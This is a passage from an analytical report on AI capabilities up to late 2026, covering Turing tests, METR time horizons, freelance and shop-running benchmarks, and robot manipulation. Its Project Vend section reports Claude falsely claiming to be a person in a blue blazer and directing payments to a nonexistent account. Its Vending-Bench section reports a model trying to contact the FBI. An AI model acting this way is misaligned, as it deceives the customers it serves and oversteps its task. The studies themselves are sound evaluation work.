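An earlier test among rock climbers had a different result. Segersven and Henttonen report that the model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers share experiences that most people lack, and they may write about them less fully than people in general write about the weather. Kapor's argument may therefore still apply to specialised physical skills when the judges have those skills themselves. It is much weaker for everyday experience, at least in short tests. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had no bodies, so their results show that a machine can pass as a person for a few minutes without one.

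### Dependence on the prompt

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, although its instructions still stated its goal. A sceptic could say the researchers passed the test by working out which character would fool people. They had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that worked best.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instruction. A model without a prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI. Developers could also train the prompted behaviour into the model, which would then need no prompt. This reply is persuasive if the question is whether a machine can pass. But they accept that the models could not easily work out what would make them seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models may be better at appearing human than at figuring out what that takes.

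The Finnish experiment weakens that concession, because a 2026 model devised a passable persona largely by itself. Segersven and Henttonen described the study to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses incomplete sentences and sometimes forgets details. The researchers added one instruction, which told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, removing a clue that judges might have used.

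Prompts may also explain much of the disagreement between the two three-party studies from early 2025. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student but to answer in formal language, which is odd for a student chatting. They criticised the slangy persona from the two-party study because it resembled Eugene Goostman, a character whose youth excuses his failings. The comparison is reasonable, but Goostman needed judges to forgive bad English and evasive answers, whereas GPT-4.5 had to persuade judges to pick it over a real person they were also chatting with.

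### Style and intelligence

Judges rarely based their decisions on how clever a partner was. In the five-minute games, 27% of their reasons were about writing style, such as a typo, and 23% were about the flow of the conversation. This brings back an old complaint about the Loebner Prize, that a machine can win by imitating typing errors.

Jones and Bergen concede part of this. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and that intelligence is no longer enough to appear human, since people now expect machines to be good at mathematics and facts. But they argue that style alone cannot make a machine win, although a superficial fault can make it lose, because in a three-party game it must seem more human than at least half of the real people it faces.

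If judges decide by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person with the wrong one, whatever either of them says. This happened in a test in Finland, where 16 of the judges took colloquial language as evidence of a human writer, in 23 rounds altogether. They were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, a judge asked what advice the players would give their 10-year-old selves. The model wrote, in colloquial Finnish, that you shouldn't worry so much about what others think. The human recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the model for the human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb.

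Passing takes more than style, because the machine must also answer unpredictable questions sensibly and remember what it has said. ELIZA could not do that, and judges identified it as a machine most of the time. Whether the test measures intelligence also matters little for the order in which abilities arrived, because the ability in question is imitating people in text, which includes imitating how they write.

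### Longer conversations

In the five-minute games, judges who faced LLaMa did slightly better in longer conversations, which suggested that more time might help judges identify it. But in the 15-minute replication, LLaMa's win rate was again 56%, and judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. GPT-5's win rate of 59% was only marginally above chance. It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its larger lead, because the two models never played under the same conditions.

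The Finnish games lasted much longer, from 30 to 100 minutes, but they involved less questioning than their length suggests. Everyone played judge and respondent at once, and judges asked about five questions each on average. The sample was also small, with 17 right answers out of 33 decisions, so the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

### Better judges

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". Rapaport (2026) uses the distinction in *Has AI Succeeded?* to argue that there is no single Turing test. An ordinary person who has one casual chat may accept a model as human when an AI expert would expose it in a careful experiment. On that view, the people in Jones and Bergen's studies fall somewhere between these two cases, because they knew that one partner was a machine and tried to identify it, but most had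 no training in doing so.

Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at telling humans from machines. This is some evidence that casual familiarity doesn't help, but the researchers did not recruit experts, let judges practise with feedback or pay them for correct answers.

One small experiment did use mostly technical people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in three-minute group chats of four. The 17 human participants, 13 of them from computing, picked out the humans with 72% accuracy. The models were small ones that anyone can download, far weaker than GPT-4.5, and their messages were more than three times as long as the humans'. So the result is weak evidence of how experts would do against a leading model.

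Other machines have been better than people at telling which speaker is human. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked them to pick the human in each pair. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, was right in 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 78%.

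Prompting the machine to adopt a persona lowered human accuracy to 40% and Claude's to 59%, but barely changed GPTZero's. GPTZero did worst on ELIZA, where it was right only 59% of the time, while Claude was right every time. GPTZero seems to detect the statistical patterns of language models rather than mechanical conversation. Its advantage may also shrink with newer chatbots, since the best detectors were newer than the models they judged.

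Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in written answers to short stories about deception and misunderstanding. They gave more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 0.3 when they had to pick the human's answer over GPT-5's, and 0.8 when they had to pick the machine's. As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. It treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine and typos as signs of a person. A simple statistical model that used such features separated the two sources with 92.5% accuracy.

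The two studies used single answers rather than live chats, but they show that machine text still contains clues that most people miss. Passing as human therefore means fooling human readers, and the models that passed in 2025 would probably fail a strict test if the judge could run the conversation through a good detector.

### Voice and personal acquaintance

Turing wanted the answers typed so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. In a spoken test, judges can use tone as a clue. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds and removed any in which the system said it was a machine. Then 397 people listened to recordings and decided whether one of the speakers was human.

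None of the nine systems passed. Listeners took them for people between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems' replies made sense and stayed consistent, but listeners could recognize them by their delivery, which had a regular rhythm, misplaced stress, and few of the breaths and hesitations that people produce without thinking. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and the least familiar 64%.

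The voice results show that the pass in text did not extend to speech for systems available by September 2025, though newer ones may do better. The test was milder than a live call because the listeners could not ask questions. Some of what was missing from the speech comes from having lungs and a throat, but a machine only has to reproduce their sound.

Imitating a particular person to their friends is harder in another way. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes about an invented emergency, such as an elephant stuck on a skyscraper. The rules banned personal questions that would have given away the answer immediately. Judges chose the system over a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real person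 over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The paper also describes other recent work in which imitations of a specific person did much better with strangers than with acquaintances.

### The missing two-hour test

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology, to future work. The Finnish games were long but had few questions and no expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, but they excluded computer science students and used an older model. Neither test comes close to the conditions Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on for their bet.

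Such a test would combine difficulties that researchers have mostly studied one at a time. Judges who knew the earlier results could use their two hours to type nonsense, try to override the prompt, return to a claim from an hour before and check whether their partner knew too much. Developers could also prepare by training a model on these attacks. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.5, so the lack of a result is not evidence that they would fail. Machines have matched ordinary people in short typed chats, a standard that GPT-4.5 had met by March 2025, but they remain untested at the strictest threshold.

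## Did practical competence at a computer arrive with conversation or after it?

In March 2025, when GPT-4.5 was already passing as human in short chats, the best language models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, the best public models could complete about half of those that take up to 27 hours. Competence at programming therefore came no later than conversation if the standard is an ordinary person, and within about 20 months after it if the standard is a professional. Models have done much worse at whole freelance projects, running a shop and work that calls for judgement. They do all of this work through a computer, so their lack of a body does little to explain the delay.

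### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without help, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can score automatically. The first set had 170. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster took 8 hours.
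2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
3. Give the same tasks to a language model that can run commands.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and read off where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were about five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, which makes k about 0.86.

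A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every 2-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

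METR timed professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average. This is a much higher standard than in the Turing tests, where GPT-4.5 only had to convince judges that it was the human, rather than the student or paid volunteer it was compared with.

### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, at about 50 minutes. METR's early estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI published in the model's safety documentation, was lower, at about half an hour. So the model best at imitating people that month and the model best at practical computer work came from different companies.

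*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a speed-up in 2024. The table starts from a horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025 and compares both rates with some later measurements. The figures for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

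| Date | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| November 2025 | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 1.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| February 2026 | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.5 hours | 6.9 hours |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours (best public models, new tasks) | 6 hours | 39 hours |

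Twenty-seven hours is about 32 times 50 minutes, which is five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. That is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, but the last row uses different tasks and the date of a report instead of a model's release, so the difference means little. The older rate is clearly too slow, because it would have produced a 27-hour horizon only in early 2028.

The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty about the human times changes the doubling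 time by less than 10% but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look less impressive. It has little effect on the rise since March 2025, because that rise began above 30 minutes, where difficulty does grow steadily with length.

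### Why these tasks do not stand for all work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, but most jobs have neither. An employee has to find out what a client wants, remember what the team agreed last month, and notice when the instructions are wrong. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness seems to delay progress without stopping it.

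Automatic scoring also helps developers train models, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each attempt. Developers have used it heavily for code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three measures, which are concentrated in those two subjects. METR's tasks are therefore close to the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

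METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as using ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen and clicking. Horizons on these screen-based tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, though they were growing at a similar rate. So in mid-2025, a model that could handle an hour or two of programming could handle only a minute or so of clicking through menus, which most office workers find much easier than programming.

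Work that needs judgement was still difficult for AI models in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, a year after rating models "clearly below the bar". Trends in such work are hard to establish, partly because there were few graders and they applied personal standards.

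### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with success rates. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

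A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon slightly below three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such gaps that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times longer than those in Google's. However, his METR-style figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI performance, not measured by METR.

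The gap is probably due partly to whose time is measured. METR times outsiders who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates concern its own research work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If that ratio applied here, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours, about the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete half the time. The ratio comes from a handful of problems at one organisation, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both measurements could be right and that a 27-hour horizon may mean less than one working day for an employee who knows the project.

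The tasks also differ in that METR confirmed a person could complete each one in its original set, while company staff may give an agent a task that turns out to be impossible. That would make agents look worse than they are, an objection Naam himself discusses. Staff may also give an agent only the tasks they expect it to manage, which would make agents look better than they are.

### Whole freelance projects

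The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests whether AI can deliver finished work that a client would pay for. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken an average of 29 hours and cost an average of about $630, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Each AI system received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

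The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Common failures included corrupted or missing files, half-finished work and poor quality. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image-making, writing and collecting data from the web.

The projects' length explains only part of this. METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time at a fifth of its horizon should succeed 20% of the time at five times its horizon. For GPT-5, five times the horizon is about 11.4 hours, almost exactly the length of the median project. If freelance projects were like METR's tasks, GPT-5 should have completed about one in five, but it completed fewer than one in fifty. Many of the projects required the system to judge how a drawing, a video or a three-dimensional model looked, which METR's tasks rarely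 do.

The index also sets a demanding human standard, because it compares AI systems with freelancers who specialised in each kind of work and were paid for the result. An ordinary person asked to produce an architectural drawing or an animated advertisement would also fail nearly every time. The index therefore shows that the AI systems of autumn 2025 could not replace a varied group of specialists, but not that they were worse than one average person at the same jobs. The leading models have improved greatly since then, so the index's first scores are a poor guide to what they could deliver in December 2026.

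### Running a small shop

Running a small shop is closer to what an ordinary person could do. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for months of simulated time. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. No single decision is difficult, but the model has to keep making sensible ones.

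Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. The human baseline was one person, who played for five hours and finished with $844. The model's average beat the person's result a month before GPT-4.5's Turing test results appeared. But its worst run finished below the $500 it started with. In one run it decided that the business had closed, and when the daily fee was still charged, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. The person played only once, so the comparison cannot show how often people fail, though few people would make those mistakes.

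Andon Labs made the simulation harder in November 2025, with a full year of trading and suppliers who might cheat. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, but no person has played the full year, so we don't know how the model compares with an actual shopkeeper.

Anthropic tried the same idea with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month from mid-March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the 50-minute horizon, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, while people from Andon Labs did the physical restocking. GPT-4.5's results came out during that month. Claude found suppliers and resisted requests for dangerous goods. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, let staff talk it into discounts, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and for about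 a day claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

Claiming to own a blazer would have done no harm in a Turing test, where the machine is supposed to invent details of a human life, but in a shop it could leave a customer waiting for a delivery that would not arrive.

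In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and had to follow fixed procedures before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Staff could still get the models to consider bad deals, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager, so Project Vend has no human baseline. The shop's improvement seems to have come as much from the procedures as from the newer models, and inexperienced human managers benefit from procedures too.

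### Reliability on easy questions

AI shopkeepers go wrong on easy tasks, and most AI benchmarks don't measure these lapses because their questions are hard. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy. They started with questions that some model had already answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

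Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with those questions than with text questions. This fits the weak results on clicking through programs and on design projects. A typed Turing test cannot reveal this weakness, because the judge sends no pictures.

A model can do well in a short chat if its best answers are good, even if it sometimes answers badly. GPT-4.5 had to seem human for only a few minutes, and a mistake could even make it more convincing. But an employer has to deal with the mistakes. Suppose an office gives a model 1,000 easy questions a day and it answers 97% correctly. Thirty answers are wrong, and because they look like the other 970, somebody has to check all 1,000 to find them.

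A model's failures matter less when a computer can check its work. If a program fails its tests, the model can try again, and four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success. In practice repetition helps less than this, because METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon. Even so, automatic checks let an employer use the best of several attempts at a program. A client who needs one good logo has to look at every attempt, and there is no second attempt at a sale once the shop has overcharged the customer.

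### The length of the lag

The Turing tests compared GPT-4.5 with ordinary people, who cannot program and would fail almost all of METR's longer tasks however much time they had. By that standard, models were better than people at programming before they passed as human in conversation.

When models are compared with professionals, the order is reversed. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Practical competence therefore lagged conversation by 20 months or less, since the finding describes models as of that month and some may have caught up earlier. The comparison favours conversation, because no one has tested whether a model can beat professional actors or undercover agents at seeming human.

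No one knows when the lag will end for work that combines many kinds of task. Models in late 2026 still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them, and METR's researchers found no use for the tests that the models designed. The clearest failures at completing whole freelance projects and running real shops date from 2025, and models have since improved so much that the gap could now be far smaller. Models also still read screens less reliably than office workers do, and reading a screen is the part of computer work most like what a robot does when it looks at a room.

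## How close are robots to human competence in physical work?

By December 2026, robot arms controlled by general AI models could do many simple tabletop jobs nearly every time, but they took minutes to do what a person does in seconds. They were much less reliable with cloth, tight-fitting parts and long household chores. Robots working for paying customers mostly repeated one job, often with people ready to take over remotely. Driving is the main exception, as driverless taxis were already carrying the public when GPT-4.5 passed as human in March 2025.

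### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday challenges for robots and demonstrated them himself. The challenges were grouped into five events, covering doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or greasy jobs, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson thought people wanted robots to do the laundry and cook, not to dance. Because an outsider chose the tasks, no company could pick the ones that suited its own robot.

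Three months later, Physical Intelligence, a company that builds vision-language-action models, had completed most of them. Its robots went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. According to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), on average they succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% progress on a task. If a finished task counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average. The company did not publish the number of attempts, so the margin of error is unknown.

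The company started with π0.6, a model it had already trained on recordings of robots doing many other things, and trained it further on each challenge. Most challenges needed less than nine hours of new recordings. To test how much the earlier robot training mattered, the company gave the same further training to an ordinary vision-language model that had never been trained on robot recordings. That model completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress. The new recordings were therefore enough only because π0.6 had already been trained on a much larger collection.

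Some of the robot's limits were physical. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot could not do the gold task in laundry. The robot also could not peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules did not allow.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 of the 15 challenges as done. In the article, he said that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thought they were at least six years away. He was especially surprised that the robots had no sense of touch. To spread peanut butter, the robot judged the pressure by watching the knife bend and the bread squash.

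But Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. The Robot Olympics showed that a robot could do most of these chores at least once, and about half the time on average under the company's own conditions, but it did not test the robot in strangers' homes.

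Physical Intelligence says that π0.5, its model from April 2025, can tidy a kitchen or bedroom it has never seen. In March 2026 the company gave its models short-term and long-term memory so that they could do jobs lasting more than ten minutes. A robot cleaning a whole kitchen, for example, has to remember which cupboards it has already dealt with, because its camera cannot show this.

### What the language model controls

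General language models can also control robots, usually with help from other software. In 2022, Google researchers built SayCan, in which a language model listed the steps for a chore, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Separate software then moved the robot. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that moving the robot turned out to be harder than listing the steps.

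A language model's score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the other software did. In Butter-Bench, a test from October 2025, Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. The models could tell it to drive, turn, take a picture or go to a point on a map, and the vacuum's own software controlled the wheels. They had to help deliver butter, which included finding the package and waiting for the person to take it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 95% for people who used the same controls.

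Butter-Bench mostly tested whether models controlling a robot vacuum understood where things were and what people were doing, and they were much worse at this than ordinary people. The vacuum had no arms, so clumsy handling cannot explain the result. Few later robot tests include people under the same conditions, so Butter-Bench is still useful even though its models are now old.

In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues had language models control several robots, mostly in simulation, and varied the control method. The table shows the results as other software took over more of the work.

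| What the language model controlled | What other software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The joints of a humanoid, by direct commands or a program the model wrote | Nothing | No model got the robot up from the floor |
| The movements of an arm's gripper | Worked out the joint movements | Models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, in 200 trials each |
| The gripper, with a cursor that measured the distance to objects | Worked out the joint movements and the distances | The best model rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks |
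| Whether to accept, change or replace each movement | A vision-language-action model proposed the movements | Every model did far better than with the gripper alone |
| The speed and direction of a robot dog | A trained controller moved the legs | The best model scored 54 out of 100 over 11 navigation tasks |

The result in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks. The vision-language-action model did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it, because the supervising models overrode good movements. Supervision did help on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could not finish alone.

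Balance is a separate difficulty because a legged robot needs commands faster than a language model can produce them. Berman and colleagues estimate that such a robot needs about 83 commands a second, while a language model that answers without reasoning first produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. In their tests of legged robots, they paused the simulation while the models worked, since otherwise every robot would have fallen over before the first answer arrived. A real legged robot can't be paused this way. An arm bolted to a bench can wait for its next command without falling, which is one reason language models have made most of their progress with arms.

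The researchers also let models steer a real robot dog, whose trained controller kept it on its feet. No model completed a lap of the office corridors. The models missed turnings, or proceeded as if they had turned when they had not. One treated a small bin as safely out of the way, walked into it and dragged it along by a leg. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped it.

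### Real arms since September 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better than earlier language models at choosing exact gripper positions. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and on its fifth attempt it painted a recognisable picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Films of demonstrations like this are evidence only for the lowest threshold.

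*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that in early trials Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and standard software calculated the joint angles. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds.

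Fitting a puzzle piece requires near-exact placement, unlike moving blocks, where errors of a few centimetres are acceptable. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, found the same weakness more generally when they compared nine language models on six tasks with real robot arms. They concluded that the models could control the arms but were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

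A month later, researchers at Apple published a much better result in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026). They connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a real Franka arm, a common research robot, and gave it 12 tasks with nine trials each. The tasks included packing tins into a bin, nesting cups and putting away every tool except the hammer. Opus succeeded in 104 of 108 trials (96%), without demonstrations or training on the tasks. Two robot models that had learned from demonstrations succeeded in 49 and 30 trials.

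Apple's software supplied camera images, a way to run code and a motion planner that moved the arm to positions the model specified. It had no ready-made routines for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model had to work these out. When the gripper could not get hold of a book lying flat, the model pushed the book partly over the edge of the table and grasped the part that stuck out. To pick up a large fruit, it pinned the fruit against something heavy, slid the gripper underneath and lifted.

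Some of Opus's lead comes from the test conditions. Its software could restart the arm after a collision stopped it, while a similar stop ended the trial for the other two models. The Apple team also designed its own tasks, and one of the other models, π0.5, was already a year and a half old. None of this explains why π0.5 succeeded in only three of nine trials with the tools and the hammer, where it sometimes picked up the object it had to leave alone.

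The Apple result is hard to compare with the Robot Olympics because Physical Intelligence's robots had training, which Opus did not, and their jobs were harder. One of those jobs, spreading peanut butter, requires steady pressure through a tool, while most of the Apple tasks only require the robot to pick up the right object and put it in the right place.

Better models account for a large part of the improvement since the Anthropic study. With the same Apple software, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35% of the time on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, while Opus 5.5, a model about ten months newer, succeeded 83% of the time. The software matters too. Opus 4.5 was among the models that completed at most 5.5% of the tasks when Anthropic gave them only gripper movements. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that poor tools caused part of the early failure.

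Controlling two arms and handling soft objects are harder. In Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF, a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials in September 2026. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model in the test to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do 143 times in a row. The robot still failed most of its trials, which included pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach and finding a hidden marker pen.

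Models trained for physical robot work still outperform general models at some tasks. In simulated tests from October 2026, one of them beat Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other general models at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were better at following instructions and judging where things were. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

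### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested language models on real robot arms in October 2026 and on a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a room with a new layout and lighting.

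GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of its other 70 attempts.

Household work produced the worst results. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model put any laundry in the washing machine and left it there. Soft clothes and awkward racks may be harder to handle than rigid parts. A general weakness in physical control could explain why the models did better on the piano and the abacus, which need a correct answer and a few exact presses, but it would not explain the conveyor task, in which the robot had to seat a part properly.

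Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. In July, no language model could get the same type of robot off the floor by controlling its joints. A ready-made walking controller therefore probably kept the robot upright, as in other recent work with humanoids. If so, the 61% measures planning, finding things and using the hands, and is very little evidence of whether a language model can balance.

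A simulation also leaves out problems such as broken plates and worn motors. Artificial Analysis did not report how well people do with the same controls, but an ordinary person using their own hands would rarely fail to put clothes in a washing machine.

### Time and cost

Opus took an average of 280 seconds to complete one of Apple's tasks, including 211 seconds of reasoning while the arm stood still. It needed three minutes to put a cube and a banana in a bowl, and ten minutes to push four cubes into a row with a spatula. The robot models were four to six times faster when they succeeded. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that their method is not yet practical, but they point out that neither is a fast robot that fails half the time.

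The computing cost of robot tasks rises steeply with difficulty. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot tests in one index, in which language models held the first two places in November 2026. On the hardest tasks of one test with real robots, the leading language model succeeded in one attempt in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. A person paid $20 an hour would cost $10, even if they took just as long.

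Across five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most of the tasks are still below the 80% mark, and robots could master every task in a test long before they can do the difficult work it leaves out.

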